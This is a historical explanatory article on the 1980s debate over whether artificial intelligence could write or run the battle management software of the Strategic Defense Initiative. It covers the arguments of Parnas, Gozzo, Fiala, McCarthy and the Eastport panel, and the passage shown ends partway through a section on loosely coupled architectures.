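# Whether artificial intelligence could write or run the battle management software of the Strategic Defense Initiative

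## What the battle management software had to do and what artificial intelligence meant in 1985

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research programme for a defence against nuclear ballistic missiles. President Ronald Reagan set it in motion on 23 March 1983 with a speech asking scientists for the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Later designs linked sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground through a network of computers. The battle management software on those computers would have to track missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and judge whether each shot had succeeded. From 1985, computer scientists publicly debated whether anyone could write such software and trust it to work the first time, and whether artificial intelligence (AI) would help.

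The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), an office under the Secretary of Defense, ran the research to give a later president and Congress the technical knowledge to decide, in the early 1990s, whether to build anything. The United States never built the shield. People disagreed from the start about how good it had to be. According to *SDI* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's own technical advisers, SDIO never embraced the goal of a leakproof defence, and its planned first phase was meant only to make Soviet planners less sure of what an attack would achieve. David Parnas, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft programs, had resigned from an SDIO advisory panel in June 1985. His *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) judged the software against the goal the President had stated. Some of the disagreement over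 software is a disagreement over this goal, since errors that are tolerable in a program that need only disrupt an enemy's plan could be fatal in one meant to stop nearly every warhead.

### One attack, from launch to impact

A Soviet intercontinental missile would have needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Its rocket burns for the first few minutes, the boost phase. The missile is easiest to find and hit then, because it is large and fragile, its exhaust is bright in the infrared, and all its warheads are still aboard. The Eastport Study Group, a panel that SDIO appointed to study the computing problem, put the boost phase at several minutes in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The Office of Technology Assessment put it at tens to hundreds of seconds and expected later missiles to have shorter boost phases.

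In that time the software has to distinguish moving exhaust plumes from the cloud and ground behind them, and open a track file for each one, a running record of its position and speed. It counts the launches and identifies the types of missile. It works out which orbiting carriers have interceptors within reach, assigns an interceptor to each chosen missile, sends the flight plan and corrects the course in flight. In one illustration from the Office of Technology Assessment, three launches within a minute make the computers ready to fire, and they order the interceptors to launch when the sensors detect a fourth. After each shot the software must decide whether the target has been destroyed and, if so, remove it from the list.

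Once the rocket burns out, the missile releases a "bus", a guided upper stage that carries on the order of ten warheads and sends each on a slightly different path. The bus can also drop decoys. During this phase, which lasts from tens of seconds to tens of minutes, one track splits into many, and the software must start sorting warheads from decoys and spent hardware. One clue is the recoil of the bus, since releasing a heavy warhead should jolt it more than releasing a light decoy.

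Midcourse is the long phase, lasting 20 to 30 minutes according to the Eastport panel. Warheads and decoys coast together through space, where there is no air to slow the lighter objects and reveal which they are. Adams, in the 1990 thesis *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, puts the load at thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. Telling the warheads from the decoys is the central problem, but aiming is not trivial either. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres a second needs 250 seconds to reach a meeting point 2,000 kilometres away, and in that time the warhead travels 1,750 kilometres. The software must therefore aim at where the warhead will be. This requires an accurate track, and because objects keep passing from one satellite's view into another's, the software must also recognise when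 two sensors are reporting the same object.

The software also had to choose which targets to save. SDIO proposed a tactic called "adaptive preferential defense". Suppose 2,000 warheads are falling on 1,000 targets, one each on 500 of them and three each on the other 500, and the defence has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If the interceptors are assigned to warheads at random, each warhead has an even chance of getting through. Half of the targets facing one warhead survive, and one in eight of those facing three, about 312 altogether. If the computers instead first cover every target facing a single warhead, 500 interceptors save 500 targets, and the other 500, used three to a target, save another 166. The total of 666 is more than twice as many, with no additional interceptors. The tactic achieves this gain only if the software can predict roughly where each warhead is headed and avoid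 using interceptors on decoys.

The terminal phase begins when the objects enter the atmosphere and may last as little as 40 seconds. The atmosphere helps separate decoys from warheads, because light decoys slow down first and then burn up, while the warheads have a protective coating and keep going. Ground computers take over the tracks from space, match them against radar, pick out the warheads and launch fast rockets at them. Everything the earlier layers missed arrives at roughly the same time, so poor work in the first minutes can overwhelm the terminal defense. Submarine-launched missiles make the task harder because their midcourse phase may be very short or absent.

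### Why the job was unusual

The Fletcher study, a Defense Department review that James Fletcher chaired in 1983, produced the size estimate used throughout the debate. Adams gives it as 10 million lines of code, with some later estimates above 40 million. All of these figures were uncertain. The Office of Technology Assessment found estimates ranging from 2 to 30 times the size of the largest existing systems, and an expert on software costs told its staff that the estimates he knew of could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

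Size was one of six characteristics that Parnas listed, and several of the others would have caused difficulty even in a much smaller program. The software had to recognise and track targets whose behaviour in flight nobody could know for certain before the battle, among decoys whose behaviour was equally unknown. Fire-control programmers build in assumptions about the target, such as how often to sample its position and what counts as noise, and the enemy could change the facts behind those assumptions on the day of the battle.

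The enemy would attack the network of computers, sensors and weapons by jamming its links and destroying its satellites. Nobody could predict which parts would still be available when the software needed them. The Office of Technology Assessment added that the system had to work amid nuclear explosions, whose effects on it engineers did not understand well.

The software also had to meet hard deadlines, since an order to an interceptor would be worthless if it came a minute late. Engineers usually meet such deadlines by working out the heaviest load the system could face and fixing a schedule that can handle it. For SDI, the load depended on how many objects the enemy launched, and the available computing power depended on how many computers had survived. Parnas concluded that nobody could predict even the worst case with confidence.

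No realistic test was possible. The United States could shoot at a few of its own missiles, but it could not stage a surprise attack by thousands. It also could not test the infrared sensors amid nuclear explosions in the sky without breaking the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Military programmers were used to finding the remaining faults after a system entered service. Parnas recalled that the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and that in Vietnam programmers left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A half-hour war would leave no time for such repairs. The program would also keep changing before any war, because it had to connect many sensors and weapons, most of them with large programs of their own that their makers would go on changing separately for years.

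Other large systems shared some of these traits. Naval air defence had hard deadlines, and the long-distance telephone network was vast. But the Office of Technology Assessment knew of no system developed under all of SDI's constraints.

### The vocabulary of 1985

Artificial intelligence had a wide and shifting meaning. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative's Battle Management/Command* (Gozzo, 1985), an Air Force master's thesis, listed natural language processing, theorem proving, robotics, automatic programming, learning and expert systems, among other things. Parnas separated two senses, which he labelled AI-1 and AI-2. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. The set of such problems shrinks over time, and arithmetic was once among them. AI-2 is a particular set of techniques, programming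 with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work but are not guaranteed to. A program can be one kind and not the other. For example, speech recognition that relies on probability theory is AI-1 but not AI-2.

The best-known product of AI-2 was the expert system, a program that reasons from if-then rules, usually ones that its builders have collected by questioning human specialists. A toy version for telling a warhead from a decoy, built on cues that the Office of Technology Assessment describes, might have three rules:

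1. If the bus recoiled when it released the object, then the object is heavy.
2. If the object is heavy and its infrared signature resembles a warhead's, then treat it as a warhead.
3. If the object slowed down while passing through a cloud of dust, then treat it as a decoy.

The program holds a store of facts from the sensors. It looks for a rule whose "if" part matches those facts, adds the rule's conclusion to the store, and looks again, so rule 1 can supply the fact that rule 2 needs. This design is attractive because a specialist can read the rules and a builder can add another without rewriting the rest. But even these few rules can cause problems. A noisy reading can make one object satisfy both rules 2 and 3, and the program then needs another rule to choose between them. An enemy can get past rule 2 by disguising warheads as decoys. A real system would have hundreds or thousands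 of rules, which could interact in many more ways.

Automatic programming meant having a computer produce a program from a description of what the program should do. A description precise enough to test or prove a program against is a specification. The remaining two terms, verification and validation, mean very different things, as a small example shows.

The Office of Technology Assessment sketches a method for detecting launches in which a satellite repeatedly scans the Soviet Union region by region. The method reports a launch when a source bright enough to be a rocket appears in the same region on three consecutive scans. If *s*(*r*, *t*) is the brightness in region *r* on scan *t* and *θ* is the threshold, the specification is that the program reports a launch in *r* at scan *t* exactly when *s*(*r*, *t*), *s*(*r*, *t* − 1) and *s*(*r*, *t* − 2) all exceed *θ*. Program verification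 is a mathematical proof that the code meets this specification for every possible sequence of scans, including those no tester would think to try.

Validation means checking whether a program that meets its specification is useful. Here it would not always be, because the sketch has an acknowledged omission in that it ignores the movement of rockets from one region to another. A missile fast enough to leave each region before a third scan would never be detected three times in a row in the same region. A perfectly verified program would therefore fail to report it, even though the proof was correct. Finding this mistake requires comparing the specification with how actual missiles behave, and for much of the SDI battle nobody had that information.

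### Writing the program and running the battle

The debate often treated two questions as one. The first was whether AI could write the battle management software in the months and years before any attack. The second was whether AI could run the battle, making decisions while the missiles were in the air. Gozzo, for instance, lists the areas where people in the Defense Department expected AI to help most. The list includes both writing the software (software generation and easier testing) and running the battle (target discrimination and sensor allocation).

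Whether AI could write the software and whether it could run it are separate questions, and the answers may differ. An automatic programming tool might produce an ordinary program, with no heuristics in it, which engineers could read, test and perhaps prove correct before anyone relied on it. A team could also write an expert system by hand and use it to sort warheads from decoys during an attack. People might catch the programming tool's mistakes when they checked the program before use, but a mistake by the expert system during an attack would take effect within seconds, with nobody to catch it.

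Almost everyone expected machines to run the battle, but that did not necessarily mean using AI. *Fast Track For C3I* (command, control, communications and intelligence), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes a defence official, Dr. Latham, on a defence that would have to be "almost automatic", with thousands of objects in the air at once. The Office of Technology Assessment found only four points at which designers were considering a human decision: raising the alert, releasing the weapons, switching to a back-up method if the first was plainly failing, and choosing tactics for the terminal phase. Software of some kind would handle everything between those points. The open question was whether it should follow methods its designers had fully worked out or rules of thumb.

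By the end of 1985 the main positions were in print. The first was that the defence needed AI. From a survey of the literature and interviews inside the Defense Department, Gozzo concluded that the use of AI in SDI battle management was inevitable, but warned that the results were opinions and perceptions. The second position was to rely on more ordinary means, above all a simpler design, but also mathematical proof and simulation. The Eastport Study Group thought the software could be built with technology that could arrive within several years, if the designers loosened the coordination between the parts of the defence instead of counting on radical new ways of programming. *Statement on SDI*, a December 1985 draft in the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, also argued against colleagues who opposed the programme because they thought its software could not be made reliable.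 Parnas, the most prominent of those colleagues, held the third position. He did not expect expert systems, automatic programming, proof or better engineering methods, alone or in combination, to produce a program that anyone would have good reason to trust before its first battle.

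## The case for letting expert systems and automatic programming do the work

Captain Lorraine Gozzo's thesis gives the most detailed account of the view that missile defence needed AI. She based it on about forty interviews at ten organisations, including the SDI office in the Pentagon. Gozzo asked which branches of AI looked most promising, what they could do for battle management, whether AI systems could be reliable, and whether they would remove the human from the decision.

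The interviews are best read as a record of what insiders hoped for and worried about; they cannot show that AI would have worked. Gozzo chose organisations that were already doing AI research and SDI work, and stayed within the defence establishment because people there seemed most likely to cooperate. Only one interviewee had a degree in AI. Most had worked in the field for less than three years and had learned it on the job, and a few said they did not know enough to answer the questions about AI. Gozzo had also planned to rank the techniques by risk, reliability and similar criteria, but found them too immature to rate. The interviewees' worries may be more informative than their hopes, since they had reason to be optimistic.

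### Expert systems in the battle

Interviewees most often wanted expert systems to sort the objects the sensors detected into missiles, decoys and debris. They also wanted the systems to assign sensors to objects and weapons to targets. They stressed that the United States should shoot only at lethal objects because it would have a limited number of interceptors. A more modest proposal was to have expert systems maintain the satellites, which might have to diagnose and repair their own faults if an attack destroyed the ground stations.

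Expert systems seemed to suit these jobs. Human experts use rules of thumb when they lack the time or understanding for a full analysis, and both would be scarce in a missile battle. Such systems had already done useful work with incomplete evidence. MYCIN diagnosed infections, PROSPECTOR helped geologists evaluate mineral sites, and XCON worked out computer configurations for customers. Gozzo also cites a design principle from Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that a system should combine several overlapping sources of knowledge with different weaknesses. Instead of relying on one decisive clue to identify decoys, a program could weigh an object's infrared signature, its behaviour in the upper atmosphere and the recoil of the bus that released it, and an enemy would have to counterfeit all three.

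One difficulty that came up in the interviews is that telling warheads from decoys depends heavily on knowing beforehand what each looks like, and the sensors might well see something new in a war. The specialists behind MYCIN had treated real infections and learned how the cases turned out, but nobody had watched a Soviet attack, so the rules for recognising one would have to come from physics, intelligence and guesswork. Combining several clues would help only if the designers had guessed correctly about most of them.

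Most interviewees were persuaded by the argument about speed. A Soviet SS-18 missile burned for about five minutes, and the American MX, which Gozzo gives as the fastest-burning missile of the time, for about 150 seconds. No person could make the necessary decisions one by one in that time, so a machine would have to. Expert systems could search a store of knowledge and reach an answer much faster than a human specialist, so interviewees expected them to respond as quickly as the defence required.

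These timings make a strong case for automation but a much weaker one for expert systems, because an ordinary program also decides faster than a person. Gozzo nonetheless concludes that AI techniques are faster and more efficient than any other kind of program. No measurement in the thesis supports this, and the one figure from the interviews is not encouraging. One interviewee estimated that processing the data from a single small sector would occupy two to five Symbolics machines, the fastest computers then available for the AI language LISP, for eight hours a day. Others said that only many processors working in parallel could keep up. Frederick Hayes-Roth, an expert-systems specialist whose survey Gozzo used, listed the need to apply broad knowledge quickly among the barriers that the technology had not yet overcome, and named command and control as an area where that need might arise.

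The interviewees disagreed about what would be left for people to do. Some held that a system fast enough to work had to be fully autonomous, while others thought the public would never accept that. One predicted that SDI would have to report officially that humans were in the loop when realistically there would be none. Most thought that a person could share in the decisions in peacetime, although some operations would still be automatic, and that in a crisis an expert system would take over and leave the person only the power to override it. One interviewee's phrase for this was "keep him in the loop but out of the way". An override could stop a system that had started firing by mistake in peacetime. It would help much less if the program had classified a warhead as a decoy, because the person would have to notice the error among thousands of objects and correct it within minutes or less.

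The interviewees also did not claim to know how to test such a system. A few called testing impossible, because the rules could combine in more ways than anyone could try. One said that the only real test would be to "fly it". Gozzo suggested that AI programs inside the system could check it periodically and report failures, or that simulators with expert knowledge of air and missile combat could replace the battle in tests. The RAND Corporation had already built a simulator of this kind, SWIRL, which simulated air raids using rules about how attackers and defenders behave. Both ideas have some value, and a self-checking program can find a dead sensor or a broken link. But neither a self-checking program nor a simulator can easily reveal that a rule about decoys is wrong if it relies on the same assumptions about decoys. Gozzo argued that the simulators helped people understand the problem,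 which they might then solve without AI.

The Pentagon was already spending heavily on AI outside SDI. In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), its office for long-range research, had started the Strategic Computing Program, which paid for parallel computers, machine vision, speech recognition and expert systems. Three military projects were meant to demonstrate the technology: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for the Navy. The naval system was the closest to SDI's needs, although it was meant to advise commanders, who would still make the decisions. DARPA's plan also mentioned missile defence as an extreme case in which people would probably have to depend almost completely on automation. Gozzo quotes DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, telling a symposium on military space that AI might allow satellites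 to work for months or years without human help. In 1985 all of this was a research agenda. Gozzo found many people working on AI but few with any hardware, and described them as "paper centers".

### How a machine would help write the program

One interviewee also predicted that the battle management program would be so long that people would need an expert system to help generate it. Another estimated that testing a single process would take 10,000 lines of code, and Gozzo thought the system might have thousands of processes. Even one thousand would require 10 million lines of test code, as much as the Fletcher study estimated for the whole battle management program. Interviewees therefore considered automatic programming one of the four most promising techniques, along with natural language processing, expert systems and the closely related "knowledge-based systems".

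*Report on a Knowledge-Based Software Assistant* (Green, Luckham and colleagues, 1983) had already set out a 15-year programme for the Air Force's Rome Air Development Center, the laboratory in New York State where Gozzo later held most of the face-to-face interviews. It was meant for software of more than a million instructions, such as that for command and control or weapons, which took over a hundred programmers several years to write and at least another decade to maintain.

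The plan grew out of an earlier failure at the Rome laboratory. According to White and Hoebel's *Summary of KBSA-5*, the laboratory had first looked into an expert system that would diagnose faults in software, much as MYCIN diagnosed infections. It concluded that this was impossible because too little formalised knowledge existed about software in general or about any particular program. This finding is also evidence against simply applying an expert system to SDI's software, since the rules it would need had not been written down.

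Green and colleagues traced the shortage to the way programmers worked. A programmer starts with an idea of what the program should do, makes hundreds of choices about how to do it efficiently, and leaves behind only the finished code, without the reasons for those choices. Efficient code also tends to be harder to understand than the idea behind it, because the programmer has replaced simple operations with complicated ones and used facts from one part of the program to save work in another. Whoever maintains the program must reconstruct all this before they can change anything safely. Green and colleagues proposed having a machine take part in every step and keep a record.

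Users would first describe their requirements in some mixture of text, diagrams, examples and formal statements, and the assistant would point out contradictions and gaps. The developers would then build a formal specification from these requirements, in a language precise enough for a computer to execute. They could run the specification as a slow prototype and find misunderstandings before writing the real program. The assistant would also paraphrase the specification in English, so that users who could not read the formal language could check it. Green and colleagues expected that the first version would usually be wrong and that several rounds of correction would follow.

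Next came the conversion into efficient code. The Office of Technology Assessment's launch detector, which reports a launch when the brightness *s*(*r*, *t*) in a region exceeds the threshold *θ* on three consecutive scans, is small enough to show how this would go. A computer that executes this specification literally must store three complete scans and make three comparisons for every region each time. A developer might instead decide to keep one running count, *c*(*r*, *t*), for each region:

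- if *s*(*r*, *t*) exceeds *θ*, then *c*(*r*, *t*) = *c*(*r*, *t* − 1) + 1
- otherwise, *c*(*r*, *t*) = 0

The program now reports a launch whenever the count is three or more. It gives the same answers as before, with one brightness comparison per region and one small number to store.

In the scheme Green and colleagues proposed, the developer would choose this improvement and the machine would carry it out, using a catalogue of transformations already proved to preserve a program's meaning. The change from three stored scans to a count resembles a standard transformation called finite differencing, which updates an old result instead of computing a new one from scratch. A real program would go through a long series of such steps, during which it would be part specification and part code. If every step preserved the meaning, the final code would meet the specification. Program verification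 would then be a by-product of writing the program instead of a separate task at the end.

The machine would also record each decision and the reason for it, and this record was meant to transform maintenance. Suppose the launch detector misses missiles that cross from one region to another. A maintenance programmer who has only the finished code sees counters that go up and return to zero, and must work out what they are for. With the assistant, the developers would change the specification so that the three bright sources could lie in the same region or in neighbouring ones. They would then "replay" the recorded steps. Most would still apply, such as the choice of how to lay out the counts in memory. The developers would revise only the counting step, because a count must now pass from one region to another. When *s*(*r*, *t*) exceeds *θ*, the new count becomes one more than the largest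 previous count in *r* or any neighbouring region. The machine would then produce new code from the corrected specification, without anyone patching the old program.

This was an attractive prospect for SDI, whose software would have to keep changing as its sensors, its weapons and the Soviet threat changed. But Green and colleagues expressly left out two goals often associated with "automatic programming". Their assistant would not produce finished code from a specification without human help, or turn ordinary English into a specification. They kept a human developer because the important choices depend on one another and there were few good methods for comparing the alternatives. Nor did anyone know in what order to make the choices, and good designers went about making them in very different ways.

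Green and colleagues expected prototypes of the complete assistant in 10 to 15 years, between 1993 and 1998. SDIO, however, was preparing for a decision in the early 1990s on whether to deploy. If the country had gone ahead then, programmers would have had to begin with whatever partial tools existed.

### What the prototypes achieved

The Rome laboratory pursued the 1983 plan through contractors, who from 1985 built separate assistants for project management, requirements, specifications and program performance. Work on turning specifications into code followed in 1988. *4th Annual Knowledge Based Software Assistant Conference Proceedings* (Sunderhaft, 1990) collects the results they presented in September 1989. The requirements assistant kept several views of the same system consistent, so that a change to a diagram also appeared in the text. The specification assistant had more than a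 hundred commands for altering a specification, and traced the consequences of each change through the rest of it. At the conference, the developers demonstrated the plan's central idea live. They derived a program from a specification, changed the specification, and replayed the derivation to get a new program. The program calculated elementary statistics such as the mean and the variance. In its overview in the proceedings, the laboratory conceded that the project was "still short of the technology needed" for a true assistant.

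Three years later the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that advises the government on technology, reviewed the first phase. Chase and Reubenstein (1992), in *An Assessment of KBSA and a Look Towards the Future*, found that the contractors had built prototypes of most parts of the assistant, but none for testing or documentation. They also reported that the most expressive specification language, GIST, could not be fully executed, while the versions that ran better could express less. This was a serious problem for SDI because the plan relied on running the specification to check whether it was right.

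The best technical result in their review was KIDS, which helped a user turn a specification into an efficient program. The user chose from a menu of design methods, such as dividing a problem into smaller ones or searching systematically through the possible answers. KIDS met the plan's early goals for combinatorial algorithms, which look for a good arrangement among a huge number of possible ones. Assigning interceptors to missiles is a problem of this type, so KIDS had some relevance to missile defence. But it covered only one kind of calculation, and much of the difficulty of the battle management software lay in connecting many such calculations across a network that had to meet deadlines while under attack.

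By the end of the 1990s Andersen Consulting had built the laboratory a single system to combine the parts. Boehm, Brown and Bose (1999), in *KBSA Life Cycle Evaluation*, judged that it was not robust enough, and could not handle large enough projects, to benefit critical defence software appreciably. They rated the ideas behind it more highly. The programme had produced useful offshoots, including tools for testing and restructuring old programs and generators that wrote parts of avionics, transport-planning and message-handling software. Commercial software had meanwhile moved in the same direction. For example, a person who changes a spreadsheet formula edits a description of the calculation and leaves the machine to produce the result.

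Boehm and colleagues also estimated how much effort a fully supported version could save on a typical missile software project. They expected commercial tools alone to reduce the effort by a factor of 2.5 by 2006, and thought that the assistant, together with a related research programme, could reduce it by a further factor of three. These forecasts came from a cost model that depended on their own ratings of tools that did not yet exist. Sixteen years after the plan, its method had succeeded in small or specialised domains, but nobody had used it to build a program of the size that the plan was written for.

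### How much of the code would have been AI

In 1988 Harvey Fiala, a software engineer at Rockwell International, argued that AI was advanced enough to supply about a third of SDI's software. Rockwell had contracts to develop SDI's space-based interceptors. As evidence, Fiala listed dozens of expert systems for space, some in daily use and others only planned. One at Rockwell designed the cabling for the space shuttle's cargo bay with less than an hour of a person's time, a job that had previously taken six days. Another, which planned shuttle missions carrying communications satellites, had cut planning time by 70 per cent and been used for four missions.

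These were real successes, but they came mostly from work on the ground in which engineers could inspect the answer before anyone relied on it. A bad cabling plan costs some time. Fiala's estimate reflects this difference, because it divides the software into two classes. Operational software would do its work before, during and after a battle. Support software would help people build, test and maintain the operational software, and train its users. For an early version of the defence, Fiala assumed 3 million lines of operational code and 5 million of support code, and estimated how much of each could be AI:

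| Type of software | Lines of code | Share that could be AI | Lines of AI code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 5.0 million | 45% | 2.25 million |
| Operational | 3.0 million | 10% | 0.30 million |
| Total | 8.0 million | 32% | 2.55 million |

Support software accounts for 88 per cent of the AI code in the 32 per cent total. If Fiala had allowed no AI in the operational software, the total would still have been 28 per cent. The percentages are judgements about what knowledge-based systems could do in general. Fiala, an engineer, also hoped that SDI would give AI "the boost that it needs" and warned that cancelling the programme would be a serious blow to the field.

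Fiala, an AI enthusiast, expected AI to contribute most as a tool for building the software, in code generators and in programs for verification, testing and maintenance. Fiala also proposed using AI in the battle itself, for tasks including guidance, communications and working out "who's doing what to whom and why", but estimated that it would account for only one in ten lines of the operational code.

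A tenth of the lines could still have carried much more than a tenth of the risk. If those 300,000 lines included the rules for telling warheads from decoys, an error in them could cause even a perfect program for assigning interceptors to waste interceptors on the wrong targets. The other 2.7 million lines would be ordinary software. Fiala, who rejected several of Parnas's arguments, expected it to mature in stages, from a simpler defence to the full one. People would still have to specify those lines, even if an assistant helped write them, and find some reason to trust them before the first attack.

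## The case that proof, simulation and simpler design would be enough

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence and the inventor of LISP, defended SDI's software in 1985. He argued that engineers could make a very large ordinary program reliable with help from mathematical proof and simulation. He did not propose using AI to write the program or run the battle. The Eastport Study Group also thought the software feasible, but it had less confidence in such techniques and more in a simpler design.

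### McCarthy's argument

McCarthy entered the debate because of Parnas, whose resignation from SDIO's computing panel the New York Times reported on 12 July 1985. Two days later McCarthy (1985) wrote to a correspondent at the Livermore weapons laboratory, offering to tell "any suitable forum" that no law of computer science stopped people from debugging even very complicated programs, and that formal mathematical methods could help.

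McCarthy soon drafted a letter. The fullest surviving text, dated 31 July, leaves the recipient's name blank. Robert Jastrow, a leading scientific defender of SDI, had delayed the letter to collect facts about the telephone network, and was asking the SDIO director's office where to send it. Letters did go out. On 12 September, in *Statement on SDI for RISKS*, McCarthy (1985) told readers of an electronic digest on the dangers of computer systems that he had made his point in letters to three Congressmen with influence over SDI's budget. Two of them were probably Senator John Warner and Representative William Dickinson, whose addresses he had noted in August. He did not mention publishing the letter, and the versions he sent may have differed from the surviving text. He had also raised the matter at a press conference during an AI meeting in Los Angeles, where reporters asked one question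 about it.

In the letter, McCarthy (1985) concludes that the opponents "have no basis in computer science for predicting its failure". This answers Anthony Ralston better than it answers Parnas. Ralston, a computer scientist whom McCarthy quotes in an August draft of *Statement on SDI*, had seen no prospect of writing 10 million correct lines of code in the foreseeable future. McCarthy replied that no principle of computer science ruled out that number or any other. Parnas, according to the New York Times report, wrote that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence" that the software was a success. That objection does not depend on correct programs being impossible, because a program can be correct without anyone having good grounds to believe it.

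The lack of such a law is also only weak evidence that a particular project will succeed. In August McCarthy told colleagues at Stanford that he had "no position on the feasibility of SDI", because nobody had settled what physical devices it would use, and that he was not familiar with the literature on software engineering. By September he was more confident, and wrote that if the physics allowed a good defence, people could write and verify the programs, although it would be "quite difficult".

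His positive case relied on two techniques. People could prove parts of the program correct and have a computer check the proofs, and they could simulate battles "even more complex and more stressing than a real attack". McCarthy (1985), in *Computing for SDI*, a file of notes and drafts, explains how the two fit together. The battle management software would react to the outside world, so a proof about it would need a model of that world, also in the form of a program. The theorem would then look something like this:

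For every environment *e* in *E*, the program *P*, when it runs against *e*, satisfies *S*.

A proof shows that the battle management program meets its specification for every missile flight, decoy and sensor reading that the designers allow for, while a simulation tests the program on only some of them.

The launch detector from the Office of Technology Assessment shows what this could achieve. Suppose *E* includes rockets of every speed and *S* requires the program to report every launch. The proof will fail on the fast rockets that the detector misses, so the designers would discover their omission without anyone firing a missile. McCarthy expected the models of the enemy's weapons to be uncertain, and thought this made proof "especially important". A designer who is unsure how fast the rockets are can put a wide range of speeds into *E*. But if nobody thinks of fast rockets and *E* leaves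 them out, the proof and every simulation will succeed.

Harsh simulations have the same limit, because they are harsh only in ways that somebody has thought of. Designers can easily simulate twice as many launches as the Soviet Union could manage, or the loss of more satellites than it could reach, and such tests would be good at finding programs that fail under a heavy load. The Eastport Study Group believed that simulation could "largely (but not completely)" replace ordinary testing if SDIO did it with unprecedented thoroughness. It warned that new sensors commonly surprise their makers, so it wanted "red teams" to invent attacks and several simulators whose results engineers could compare. But it also wanted the simulators to use the same abstractions and models, so that they would give similar results. Comparing them could then reveal programming errors, but not a mistake about decoys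 that they all shared.

McCarthy also argued that the software did not need to be perfect to deter an attack. In a letter to the Stanford student newspaper, McCarthy (1987) wrote that a well-tested program could still contain bugs, but that a single attack would be unlikely to trigger them. This argument has some statistical support. If a program gets through 1,000 simulated battles without failing, and the real battle is a random draw from the same range of battles, then its chance of failing is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the Soviet Union would choose the battle, and would have good reason to choose one unlike the simulations. McCarthy could reply that Soviet decoys and other penetration aids would also depend on software that was hard to debug. That would make an attack riskier, which helps if the defence only has to deter one.

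Finally, McCarthy thought SDI could afford to spend unusually large sums on software if it proved critical. In the December draft of *Statement on SDI*, he wrote that hardware had caused most of the failures, delays and cost overruns in earlier space and military programmes, and that software had been a small part of the programmes' cost. He admitted that these were impressions from reading newspapers, and listed the questions a proper survey would have to answer. Fourteen months later he still knew of no systematic study.

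The Eastport panel also expected software to account for only a few per cent of the total cost. It warned that this would tempt designers to save money on satellites by writing cleverer programs, and that "excessively complex software can not be produced at any cost".

### The telephone comparison

McCarthy's main evidence that the task could be done was the software AT&T used when the country changed over to electronic telephone switching. McCarthy put it at 50 million lines of code, compared with the Fletcher study's estimate of 6 to 10 million instructions for SDI. It had 14,000 interconnections between nodes, compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI. It had "worked well from the moment it was put into operation", although nobody had tested it "in battle".

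These numbers are less reliable than they look. In an earlier wording, McCarthy described the telephone program as about as long as the 10 million instructions expected for SDI. The figure of 50 million appeared after Jastrow made his enquiries. The letter also compares lines with instructions, which are different units, and does not explain what counts as an interconnection. Still, the telephone software was enormous, and even the smaller figure would support McCarthy's claim that people had already built software of about the right size.

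The critics' better replies were about how the telephone software had become reliable. The Office of Technology Assessment stated that the long-distance telephone system had become highly dependable "only after extensive operational use and modification". The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) quotes this passage in order to dispute its conclusion. The OTA's statement is compatible with McCarthy's account if the program worked fairly well on the first day and much better some years later. McCarthy conceded in 1987 that bugs in large systems sometimes "turned up years later". A telephone company's engineers can find such a fault, repair it and learn from it, and the company can go on serving its customers, but SDI would have had no such chance in a half-hour war.

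Telephone callers are also not trying to defeat the exchange. Their calls follow habits, so one working day's traffic is a good guide to the next, and a program that has handled millions of calls has already handled most of the situations that will arise. McCarthy's argument about leftover bugs works best under these conditions. Soviet planners, by contrast, would have studied the defence for weaknesses and tried to attack in unexpected ways.

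The telephone network may be better evidence for a particular kind of design than for large programs in general. Most calls are independent of one another, so much of the network can keep working when one part fails. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute that supported SDI, made a similar point in its reply, arguing that the critics had wrongly assumed that a central computer would coordinate the whole defence. It did not dispute the history of the telephone software.

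### The debate at MIT

This question of design was already prominent in October 1985, when four computer scientists debated SDI's computing requirements at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a page introducing his own articles from the period, that the national press covered the event. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, who was known for criticising his own field, spoke against the programme. Charles Seitz and Danny Cohen, both members of the Eastport panel, took the other side. Parnas had left that panel in June, and its report thanks him by name.

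Bowyer, in *Video Review*, summarises a recording of the debate. Parnas argued that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed". Weizenbaum held that nobody could write the software because nobody could know the system's specification in advance. Seitz replied that feasibility depended heavily on the architecture, meaning how designers divide the defence into parts and connect them, and outlined a hierarchical one. Cohen suggested that the size of the software might even become "an asset rather than a liability". In this summary, Seitz's case depends on choosing a good architecture, and the panel explained in its December report what that would mean.

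### A defence in loosely connected parts

SDIO had commissioned ten studies of possible architectures, and the Eastport Study Group considered none of the ones it reviewed feasible. The contractors had worked out the sensors and weapons in detail but treated the battle management software as something they could add afterwards, for less than 5 per cent of the total cost. The group thought the resulting software would have been too complicated to build successfully or to test.

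The panel foresaw no breakthrough that would allow anyone to write "10 million lines of error-free code", and did not expect automatic programming, program verification or AI to be enough on their own to make such designs workable. It argued that every useful program of any complexity contains errors, so designers should first reduce their number and then make sure the system could survive the rest. It cited the space shuttle as an example. Software errors had delayed launches, but the shuttle had never encountered one in the code that controlled its ascent and descent.

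The most important way to reduce errors was to reduce coordination. The Fletcher study had used an idealised model in which every sensor and weapon had all the information relevant to its job. Contractors had copied this model closely, although the study had warned that it was not a design manual. Keeping the same complete data in hundreds of computers is difficult. A bank has to do something similar, because losing a single transaction makes its accounts wrong. The panel pointed out that missile defence can tolerate lost data better, since a satellite can rebuild its data from new sensor readings.

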